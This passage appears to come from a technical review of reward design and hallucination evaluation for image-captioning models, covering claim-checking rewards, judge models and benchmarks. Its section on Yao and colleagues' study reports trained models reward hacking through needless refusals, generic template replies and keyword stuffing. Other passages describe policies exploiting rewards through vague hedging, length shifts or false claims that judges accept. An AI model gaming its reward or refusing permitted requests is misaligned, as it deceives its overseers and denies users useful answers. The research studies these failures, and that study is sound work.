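Removing the image lowered factuality by only 0.11 points, while removing the reference eliminated the gain. On DecapBench, the version without the image kept about 82% of the gain in precision, and the version without the reference kept about 61%. A reward that compared two texts therefore did nearly as well as one that also had the image. Lu and colleagues present these results as support for their design, which needs the reference to locate the facts before judging them, but the results also mean the final check against the image added little.

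The reference still carried information from the image, because the starting model wrote it with the image as input. If that model wrongly puts the dog near the water in one caption out of five, most references won't mention water, and comparing a caption with the reference can penalize the error. If it does so in four captions out of five, the reference will usually repeat the error, and only the image could correct it. The small difference may therefore mean that most of the errors these tests detect were occasional, but the published results don't separate occasional errors from frequent ones.

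An ablation in *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. *BalCapRL* splits the policy's caption and a reference caption into claims and calculates three rewards. The first is precision, as in the example above. The second is recall, the share of the reference's claims that a language model finds in the policy's caption without access to the image. The third rates clarity, fluency and coherence. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on DCScore, which combines precision and coverage.

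| Rewards used | DCScore | Average caption length |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 43.3 | 131 |
| All three | 52.0 | 203 |
| Without precision | 41.2 | 163 |
| Without recall | 51.8 | 152 |
| Without the language score | 53.4 | 375 |

Here the image check was essential and the comparison with the reference nearly irrelevant. But the two experiments removed different things. VCap still penalized claims that contradicted the reference when it lost the image, whereas BalCapRL without precision had no penalty for false claims. A closer match to BalCapRL without precision is VCap without its correctness score, which made the model slightly less factual than the untrained one. Both results show that the reward has to penalize false claims. VCap's results suggest that a good reference text can supply most of that penalty, but Ye, Saveris and colleagues didn't test whether it can.

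Without a reference, VCap's judge had to rate a whole caption from the image, and factuality didn't improve. BalCapRL's VLM still had a list of separate claims to verify without a reference, and DCScore rose by 8.5 points. This fits the ClaimDiff-RL comparison, in which whole-caption scores did worst. A judge with an image seems to need something specific to check, either a difference from another caption or a single claim.

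A poor reference can be worse than none. When Ye, Saveris and colleagues replaced their references, written by GPT-5-mini, with older ones by GPT-4V, DCScore fell to 46.8, below the 51.8 they got without the recall reward. This goes against the prediction that a weak reference only slows learning, although BalCapRL, unlike VCap, doesn't check the reference's claims against the image. The reference also sets the permitted caption length, so it still had some influence when they removed the recall reward.

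Two other details mattered more than the recall reward. One is that a claim counts towards precision only if a person could point to what it describes. Without this rule, DCScore fell to 39.2, and the policy filled its captions with remarks like "the scene evokes calm". Such remarks give the reader almost no information, but a VLM has little basis for rejecting them.

How training combines the rewards also matters. Ordinary GRPO adds them up before comparing the captions in a group, so the reward that varies most has the most influence. Ye, Saveris and colleagues standardize each reward within the group before adding them. With a plain sum, DCScore fell to 38.0, below the untrained model's score. Tang and colleagues gave correctness most of the weight in CCCaption for a similar reason.

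### When the visual evidence is a list of words

Asking a VLM to check every claim is expensive, so it is tempting to extract the visible facts once and match words against them. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on safety questions, where a model should answer harmless requests about an image and refuse risky ones. They trained versions of Qwen3-VL from 2 to 32 billion parameters with GRPO and three rewards:

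1. The outcome-only reward depends on whether the policy refuses. Refusing a risky request earns 3 points and answering it loses 3. Answering a harmless one earns 1.5 and refusing it loses 1.5.
2. The answer-aware reward adds up to 3 points for using the words of a reference answer, and reduces the points for refusing or answering.
3. The evidence-aware reward also gives credit for words from a list of visible things, about 19 per image, which a VLM extracted before training. It deducts points for content words found in neither the list nor the reference answer.

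None of these rewards takes the image as input during training. In this report's terms, the third is a caption-based reward, although it is meant to check visual evidence.

The outcome-only reward encourages the policy to refuse when it is unsure. If a request is risky with probability *p*, refusing has the higher expected reward when 6*p* exceeds 3(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above one third. The reward also gives any answer to a harmless request the same 1.5 points, whatever it contains, and a length penalty subtracts 0.01 points per word, so a brief, generic reply can score as high as a useful one.

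A much larger VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the trained models' responses with access to the image, the risk label and a reference answer. It counted a response as reward hacking if it refused needlessly, fell back on a template or ignored the request. These are the hacking rates on 320 test questions with clear-cut labels:

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
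| Answer-aware | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Evidence-aware, word list | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less under every reward, but size didn't solve the problem. With the outcome-only reward, the 32B model's responses were worse than those of its supervised starting model in 54.9% of comparisons, and the average rating fell by 0.64 on a ten-point scale. With the answer-aware reward, the average rating rose at every size, by 0.01 to 0.48 points, but 26.4% of the 32B model's responses were still worse than the starting model's.

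Borderline requests increased hacking further. When Yao and colleagues included them in training and testing, the 2B model's hacking rates rose to 48.1% with the outcome-only reward, 30.6% with the answer-aware reward and 36.7% with the word list. The outcome-only reward gives 2 points for refusing a borderline request and 0.5 for answering it, so it rewards over-refusal.

Rewarding word matches with a reference answer, which doesn't use the image, gave the largest improvement of any reward change. It lowered the rate by 17.1 points in the 2B model and 6.4 in the 32B model. Some of that drop may come from the change in points for refusing. The judge may also favour the answer-aware models, because it compares responses with a reference and these models had learned to reproduce the wording of such references. Most of the judge's criteria concern needless refusals and generic replies, so the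 result is weak evidence about invented details.

Yao and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning creates new failures. Their evidence is that, in several settings, hacking was more common when a response earned a higher reward than the starting model's response to the same question. This shows that the reward favoured bad responses, but not that the failures were new, since the starting model may have refused needlessly too. The falling ratings under the outcome-only reward are better evidence that training did harm.

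### Does the checker's reliability decide the outcome?

Adding the word list raised the hacking rate by 2.2 to 3.4 points at all four sizes. On chart questions, adding a visual check lowered the rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. For this check, Qwen3-VL-235B received the image during training and judged whether each response was grounded, partly grounded or not grounded in it. Yao and colleagues conclude that "verifier reliability, not information quantity" determines whether visual evidence helps.

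The conclusion is plausible, but this comparison can't establish it because the word list and the VLM judge were used on different tasks, with different starting rates and different kinds of failure. A judge can look up the numbers and labels in a chart, whereas the safety questions depend largely on whether to refuse. Separating the effect of the checker from that of the task would require testing a word list on charts and a VLM judge on the safety questions, and measuring how often each checker is right.

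Another weakness of the chart result is that the same VLM judged grounding during training and in the final test, so the test can miss unsupported explanations that the VLM wrongly rewarded. A fall of 1.5 points is small enough for these misses to matter.

The size of the harm from the word list is also uncertain. For the 2B model, the 2.2-point difference is about seven answers, and the standard error of each rate is about 2.5 points. Chance is a less likely explanation, though, because the difference goes in the same direction at four model sizes and is larger on borderline requests.

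Even if the harm is real, its cause is unclear. Yao and colleagues attribute it to keyword stuffing, in which the policy names visible objects without using them. The refusal "I can't help with this image of a dog, an umbrella and a rope" would indeed earn credit for evidence. But naming three of 19 listed items adds only about 0.3 points, while refusing a harmless request scores 1.25 points lower than answering it. The deduction for unlisted words could do as much damage. It penalizes "parasol" if the list contains only "umbrella", which discourages correct answers in the policy's own words. The experiment introduced both terms at the same time, so it can't show which one was responsible.

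Yao and colleagues recommend a VLM judge or a hard gate instead of a word list. Their example of a gate is PEARL, a 2025 method by Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, in which a checklist of questions about the image determines whether the reward for the reasoning counts. If a correct final answer is worth 1 point and correct perception another 0.5, a policy that misreads a diagram but reaches the right answer by luck still gets 1 point from an additive reward. A gate gives it nothing, however many objects it names.

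However, a gate needs accurate checks. If the policy must pass five questions and the program marks each correctly 87% of the time, with independent errors, the gate wrongly blocks about half of the responses that should pass. Like a question-answering reward, a gate also covers only what is on the checklist.

In their last experiment, Yao and colleagues used a reward that ignored both the image and the request. It gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for similar wording and −1 for everything else, with a further penalty for long responses. By the exact solution for a KL-penalized policy, a six-point advantage at their β of 0.04 multiplies the odds by e^150, so the best policy refuses everything. The hacking rates after two passes through the data therefore depend mainly on how quickly each algorithm approaches that policy. They were 48% to 53% with GRPO and 67% to 68% with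 RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average of the others in its group. With DAPO, the rate was 67.2% in the 2B model and 45.5% in the 8B model. Using a slower algorithm doesn't correct a bad reward, though it may leave more time to notice one.

### Mistakes that the checker shares with the policy

Random mistakes by a checker do less damage than one might expect. Suppose it judges any claim correctly with probability *a*, whether the claim is true or false. A caption with precision *P* then has an expected score of

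$$(1-a) + (2a-1)\,P$$

At *a* = 0.87, the example caption scores about 0.75 on average, and the version without water scores 0.87. The gap shrinks from 0.17 to 0.12, but the more accurate caption still scores higher. Random errors therefore slow training without changing its direction.

If the checker and the policy share an error, the reward can favour keeping a false claim instead of removing it. For example, a checker that always mistakes pale sand for water will accept "near the water" for a beach photo that shows only sand. Precision then no longer favours removing the claim, and any reward for detail favours keeping it. A VLM checker trained on images and captions similar to the policy's may well have the same biases about beaches.

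The 87% figure comes from *ClaimDiff-RL*, in which three human experts reviewed about 300 errors that Gemini had reported. The audit therefore doesn't measure how many errors Gemini missed, but other results suggest that it misses quite a few. For the same captions on the 160-image test, Gemini reported 1.52 hallucinations per caption with a human reference and 0.97 without one. Unless the extra verdicts were wrong, the reference helped Gemini catch hallucinations that it otherwise missed.

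Gemini wrote the references and the captions for the initial training, gave the reward, and evaluated the results. As a partial check, the paper compared Gemini's hallucination counts with those of GPT-5.2. The rank correlation was 0.65 for captions from the model before reinforcement learning and about 0.45 for each of the two models trained with difference rewards. The paper attributes the drop to the remaining errors being subtler. Alternatively, training may have removed the errors Gemini detects and left those it doesn't. A human count of all errors before and after training would help distinguish these explanations.

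Lu and colleagues had human annotators confirm or reject problems that a VLM had proposed in captions of 500 images. The annotators confirmed 494 false statements in the trained model's captions, about one per image, compared with 442 to 996 for four larger models. The reward agreed modestly with the human rankings, on 61.1% of pairs of captions of the same image. This figure counts ties as agreement, and Lu and colleagues put chance at 50%.

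### Length and cost

Rewarding correct claims can still teach the policy to write shorter captions. In BalCapRL, average caption length fell from 131 to 81 when Ye, Saveris and colleagues removed the length rule, even with the recall reward still in place. With only an upper limit, the average was 80. Their solution sets the language score to zero unless the caption is between half and twice as long as the reference, which gave an average of 203. Allowing captions up to four times the reference's length raised DCScore from 52.0 to 55.4, but a judge comparing whole captions favored them much less.

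A model can also avoid errors by being vague, since a claim like "The dog may be near water" is hard to prove false. The judge in *ClaimDiff-RL* therefore treats hedging as an error when the image is clear. A separate program, which uses only the text, reduces the reward by about 10% for each hedge beyond one per 90 words. Without this program, hedges rose from 0.89 to 1.75 per 100 words.

VCap has the opposite problem, with captions that averaged 1,511 words in the human evaluation, compared with 351 to 497 for the other four models. VCap's captions omitted the fewest facts in total and had few errors for their length, but few readers want such a long description of a photograph. On one of the two video benchmarks, the error rate rose from 11.8% before training to 13.7% after two rounds, while coverage rose from 71.7% to 83.6%.

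Each extra claim also adds to the cost of checking a caption. The ClaimDiff-RL training set has 10,000 images with eight captions each. If each caption makes 30 claims, checking them separately takes 2.4 million calls to a VLM, compared with 80,000 for one score per caption. ClaimDiff-RL and VCap save money by asking the judge to list all the problems in a single response, but it may overlook some when it checks a long caption in one pass. Ye, Saveris and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a cheap judge and still improved their captions, and they expect a stronger judge to do better.

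## How hallucination is measured, with and without the image

A test scores a model's answers after training much as a reward scores them during training, so it can miss the same errors. If both compare answers with captions, a model can keep stating every false detail that the captions neither confirm nor contradict and still appear to have improved.

### Counting objects

CHAIR, the measure that Rohrbach and colleagues introduced, has two versions:

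$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

A program finds the object words in a caption and matches them to COCO's 80 categories. An object counts as hallucinated only if its category appears in neither the image's object labels nor the human captions.

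CHAIR counts only objects in the 80 categories. In "A dog lies under a yellow umbrella near the water", the program finds the dog and the umbrella but ignores the water, so the sentence gets a perfect score of 0. If the model had invented a surfboard instead of the water, CHAIR_i would be 1/3. The metric also doesn't penalize calling the umbrella red or leaving out the people.

CHAIR_s also depends on caption length. If each object mention has an independent 5% chance of being false, 14% of captions that name three objects contain a hallucination, compared with 40% of captions that name ten. CHAIR_i is 5% in both cases. CHAIR_s is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of labelled objects that the captions mention.

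Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained a small reward model to separate a VLM's good outputs from its bad ones. They used CHAIR both to decide which training captions were good and to test the result. Picking the best of 16 captions with this reward model lowered CHAIR_s by 5.1 points compared with the VLM's ordinary output. But the reward model's accuracy on VL-RewardBench was only 61.5%, compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for two versions trained without the CHAIR labels. The rest of the training data may explain part of that gap, since 70% of the pairs were answers to questions, not captions. They acknowledge that the lower CHAIR_s means the captions mention fewer COCO objects that aren't in the image, not that they are more faithful in general.

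### Comparing an answer with a written one

Sun and colleagues designed MMHal-Bench to test for more than hallucinated objects. Its 96 questions combine eight question types, such as counting and spatial relations, with twelve topics. GPT-4 judged the answers, but its public interface accepted only text in 2023, so it received the question, the model's answer, the names of objects in the image and a human-written answer.

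GPT-4 agreed with people in 94% of cases about whether answers from two VLMs, LLaVA and IDEFICS, contained a hallucination. But Sun and colleagues had chosen the questions because LLaVA hallucinated on them, so a judge that always reported a hallucination would probably have agreed with people about most of LLaVA's answers. The check also covered only two early models. If later training removes the errors that can be found by comparing a response with the human answer, a text-only judge will have more trouble finding the rest. For example, if the human answer to "How many umbrellas are there?" is "One" and the model replies "One, with a wooden handle," GPT-4 can't tell whether the handle is wooden.

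Sun and colleagues also warn that short or evasive answers can score well, and recommend reporting LLaVA-Bench alongside. One of their own experiments shows why. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA with different kinds of additional data:

| Data added | POPE (F1) | MMHal-Bench (0 to 6) | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 1.3 | 81.0 |
| Yes/no questions | 82.0 | 2.0 | 30.4 |
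| Multiple-choice questions | 79.8 | 1.1 | 34.7 |
| Captions | 77.6 | 1.5 | 46.6 |
| All three | 82.7 | 1.8 | 86.3 |

The model trained only on yes/no questions scored 2.0 on MMHal-Bench, just below Fact-RLHF's 2.1, but its general answer quality collapsed. It had presumably learned to answer in a word or two. Short answers aren't enough for a high score, since the model trained on multiple-choice questions also lost most of its general quality and scored only 1.1. But anyone choosing a model by MMHal-Bench alone would have picked the yes/no version over the one trained on all the data, which was far more useful.

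A text-only judge works well when the reference contains the whole answer. *HallusionBench* (2023) uses GPT-4 to compare yes/no answers with the correct ones and finds a negligible difference from manual grading. *VisionThink* (2025) uses a language model the same way, scoring each answer 1 or 0, and reports no mistakes in a user study of 1,000 cases. If those cases were a random sample, the true error rate is probably below 0.3%. A long description has no such reference, because nobody can write down everything a correct description might include.

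Like CapRL's reward, Prism scores a caption by how many questions a language model can answer from it, but Prism takes its questions from existing visual tests. Tang and colleagues used nine of these tests, on subjects from charts to mathematics.

Unlike CHAIR and MMHal-Bench, Prism penalizes omissions directly. Like CapRL's reward, it misses false claims that no question covers. Its score also includes questions the language model can answer without a caption, and a run with empty captions would measure that share.

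### Measures that use the image

Li, Wen and colleagues, who built the blind reward model, gave GPT-4o the images when they used it to grade MMHal-Bench. A judge with the image can check the umbrella's handle even if the human answer doesn't mention it. Scores from this version aren't comparable with those from the original, because both the judge and the information it receives changed. Even when the judge sees the image, a short answer has fewer claims that could be wrong.

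Claim checking measures the precision of everything a caption mentions, but not how much of the image the caption covers. Tang and colleagues used claim checking as both a reward and a test, so a rise in the score could mean either that the captions became more accurate or that the policy learned which false claims a VLM tends to accept.

CapArena is the pairwise test of whole captions in which CapRL-3B scored 17.56. A caption can lose a comparison because of what it omits. The score is an average of very different results, 1.33 against Claude 3.5 Sonnet but 30.67 and 20.67 against two open models. Tang and colleagues cite a high correlation between CapArena's rankings and human preferences, but rankings average over many comparisons and can be right even if many single verdicts are wrong. A model can also win more often without hallucinating less, as CapRL-3B's results showed.

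POPE needs no judge model, because a program checks the VLM's yes/no answers against object annotations. Half of the objects it asks about are present, so a model that always says yes has an accuracy of 50% but an F1 of 67. Papers therefore have to report the share of "yes" answers alongside the F1 score. POPE counts missed objects only if its questions name them, and it tests whether a model recognizes an object when asked about it. Sun and colleagues found that yes/no results sometimes disagree with the detailed descriptions a model writes. For example, a model can correctly answer that an image has no surfboard and still mention one in its caption.

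### Judges that receive the image but hardly use it

Whether an image-aware judge is better than a blind one depends on how much it uses the image. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) had each VLM choose between the same pairs of answers with and without the image. They used VL-RewardBench and *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), which compares VLM judges with human annotators. The figures are percentages of pairs on which the judge agreed with the human preference.

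| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | Without | VL-RewardBench, with image | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 65.5 | 61.1 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 64.9 | 56.3 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.2 (90B) | 65.3 | 62.5 | 59.5 | 55.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 56.2 | 53.3 | 44.8 | 42.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (34B) | 59.0 | 60.0 | 48.8 | 46.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 (8B) | 65.4 | 65.5 | 56.0 | 54.1 |

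The image never added more than about four points. For GPT-4o on VL-RewardBench, the gain of 3.2 points is about 40 of 1,250 pairs.

Zou and colleagues trace this to a preference for informative answers, meaning those that add explanations, facts or examples. They had GPT-4o decide from the text alone which answer in each pair was more informative. People preferred the less informative answer in 32% of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs, usually because the other one was wrong. GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge was 59 points lower on those pairs than on the rest. Given its overall accuracy, this gap implies that it was right about 85% of the time when the better answer was also the more informative one, and 26% when it wasn't.

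Length explains only part of the gap, which was still 45 points after Zou and colleagues equalized the length of the answers. A VLM often answered the question correctly when asked directly but chose the wrong answer when it acted as judge, so the judges' errors don't always come from misreading the image. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) similarly finds that judges reliably rejected altered answers when both the visual claims and the reasoning were wrong, but were substantially less accurate when only the visual claims were wrong.

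Pairwise tests such as CapArena are the most prone to this bias, because a caption with more invented detail also looks more informative. Zou and colleagues reduce it by having the judge first correct the candidate answers against the image, then compare the originals with the corrected version. This raised accuracy by up to 9.8 points. The correction gives the judge specific text to check against, which also helped in the claim-level rewards.

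Their comparison covers only judges without a reference answer, so it doesn't show how an image-aware judge would compare with MMHal-Bench's original judge, which had a human answer but no image. A human answer may well help a judge more than an image it barely uses.

Overall accuracy can also miss changes in individual verdicts if the image corrects as many as it spoils, so *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) counts changed labels. Thirteen VLM judges labelled the same items from text alone, with a matching image and with a misleading one. Because any edit to a prompt can change some labels, a control kept the image and deleted only the paragraph telling the judge to ignore it. The paper concludes that irrelevant images made the judges less stable without giving them useful information.

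Editing the image is a more precise test. If a text says that a yellow beach umbrella is red, recolouring the umbrella red in the photograph makes the claim true, and a judge that uses the image should change its verdict. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, calculate how often the verdict changes after such edits and subtract how often it changes when they only re-encode the image. Averaged over four datasets, the result ranged from −0.01 for Llama-3.2-Vision to 0.70 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

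A judge that uses the image can still score low, because it may fail to notice the edit. On one dataset, Llama-3.2-Vision scored 0.00 after edits, yet on the original images it rated the correct text above the false one in all 22 cases. A judge that ignored the image would do so at most half the time. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore recommend always reporting error detection on unedited images as well. On that measure, GPT-4o averaged 65%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 50% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 87%, so newer judges may use the image considerably better than those in the table above.

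### Benchmarks for reward models

*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,250 pairs of answers, of which 749 test hallucination, 318 test reasoning and 183 cover general questions. The hallucination and general parts include only pairs that four small VLMs all misjudged, and people then verified the labels. Most of the tagged errors concern whether an object exists. The preferred answer is longer about as often as it is shorter, so length alone doesn't help a judge pick it.

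VL-RewardBench scores measure performance on deliberately hard cases. Qwen2-VL-7B judged only 19.1% of the hallucination pairs correctly, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because it was one of the four models used to filter for hard pairs. Gemini models scored above 95% on randomly chosen pairs.

Trained reward models now outperform the general-purpose judges of 2024. The table includes VL-MDR, from *Learning What Matters* (2026), and its competitor Skywork-VL-Reward. It also includes the largest model from Li, Fan and colleagues, which adds a simple scoring head to an otherwise unchanged 32-billion-parameter VLM.

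| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.8 | 72.5 | 64.2 | 67.2 |
| Skywork-VL-Reward (7B) | 65.8 | 79.8 | 60.9 | 73.0 |
| VL-MDR (7B) | 71.3 | 75.2 | 69.1 | 73.1 |
| Li, Fan and colleagues (32B) | 47.5 | 81.0 | 66.3 | 72.4 |

Three models have overall scores within a point of each other, but their scores differ by up to six points on hallucination and 24 on general questions. The overall score is therefore a poor guide for someone who wants to reduce hallucination.

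Some published subset scores are also unreliable. *MR. Judge* (2025) reports that an outdated script mixed up parts of the general and hallucination subsets, affecting the results of Zang and colleagues. IXC-2.5-Reward's 62.5% on hallucination may therefore understate its performance. BaseReward's scores have a similar problem. Weighted by the published subset sizes, its three scores would average 86.1%, but Zhang and colleagues report 82.2% overall, so its 92.2% on hallucination is best not compared with the scores in the table. The gap of about 30 points between Zhang and colleagues' text-trained and image-trained models is probably too large for such a mix-up to explain, but its exact size is uncertain.

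The hallucination pairs come from POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V, which researchers also use to train reward models. Unless researchers remove the overlap, a reward model may have trained on some of the test pairs. Even without overlap, it can recognise the datasets' style.

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is broader, with 5,211 pairs on six subjects, but has no separate hallucination score. The best judges reached 72% in early 2025. Unlike most hallucination tests, the benchmark is sensitive to coverage, because its annotators counted major omissions in long answers as errors. For example, "this is a photo of a person" fails as a detailed caption.

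One part of the benchmark can be solved without the image. It has 508 pairs about social bias, with questions such as whether the person in a photograph is rich or poor, and the preferred answer is always "unclear". A program that always picks "unclear" would therefore get every pair right. Li, Fan and colleagues trained two versions of their reward model in the same way, but on VLMs of different sizes. The two versions scored 99.8% and 18.7% on this part, a gap the researchers attribute to opposite preferences about length.

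A successor, Multimodal RewardBench 2, also includes image generation and editing. *MJ1* (2026) gives accuracies of 70% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 and about 64% for the best open models. Khanbayov and Kurban cite 75% to 80% for the strongest model and over 90% for people.

A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee better answers either. Li, Wei and colleagues found correlations above 0.9 between six judges' accuracy on VL-RewardBench and the improvement from using each judge to pick the best of eight answers, but they measured that improvement on exam questions, not on hallucination. Li, Fan and colleagues found no consistent relation between benchmark scores and answer quality across eight captioning and question-answering settings. They also trained two reward models that scored 59.7% and 60.3% on Multimodal RewardBench but 72.0% and 78.4% on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs.

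### What a convincing test needs

The judge has to be independent of the reward, and a different model isn't enough if it receives the same captions. If the reward compared answers with captions or object lists, the test needs a judge, human or model, that checks the image. If a VLM gave the reward, people should check at least a sample of the answers, since another VLM may accept the same false claims. The test also needs enough questions. MMHal-Bench has 96, so at a hallucination rate of 50% the standard error is about five percentage points, which is too large to detect small improvements reliably.

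The test needs to measure both the hallucination rate and coverage on the same answers. For captions, coverage can be the share of annotated objects that the caption mentions or, better, the share of facts it mentions from a human-written list. Prism can also measure coverage if the reward didn't use the same kind of questions.

Caption length affects the number of false claims per caption, CHAIR_s, and many judges' preferences, so it needs its own control. The simplest method is to request captions of the same length from the model before and after training. A 45-point gap remains for GPT-4o even when lengths match, so matching them doesn't make a judge neutral and can't replace the coverage measure.

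The last requirement is to repeat the evaluation with the images removed or swapped. Withholding the image from the judge shows how many of its verdicts depended on the text. Checking each caption against a different photograph shows whether the captions have become more generic. Suppose precision rises from 85% to 95% after training, but precision against randomly chosen other photographs rises from 20% to 60%. The captions contain fewer errors, but mostly because they now make claims that are true of many pictures.
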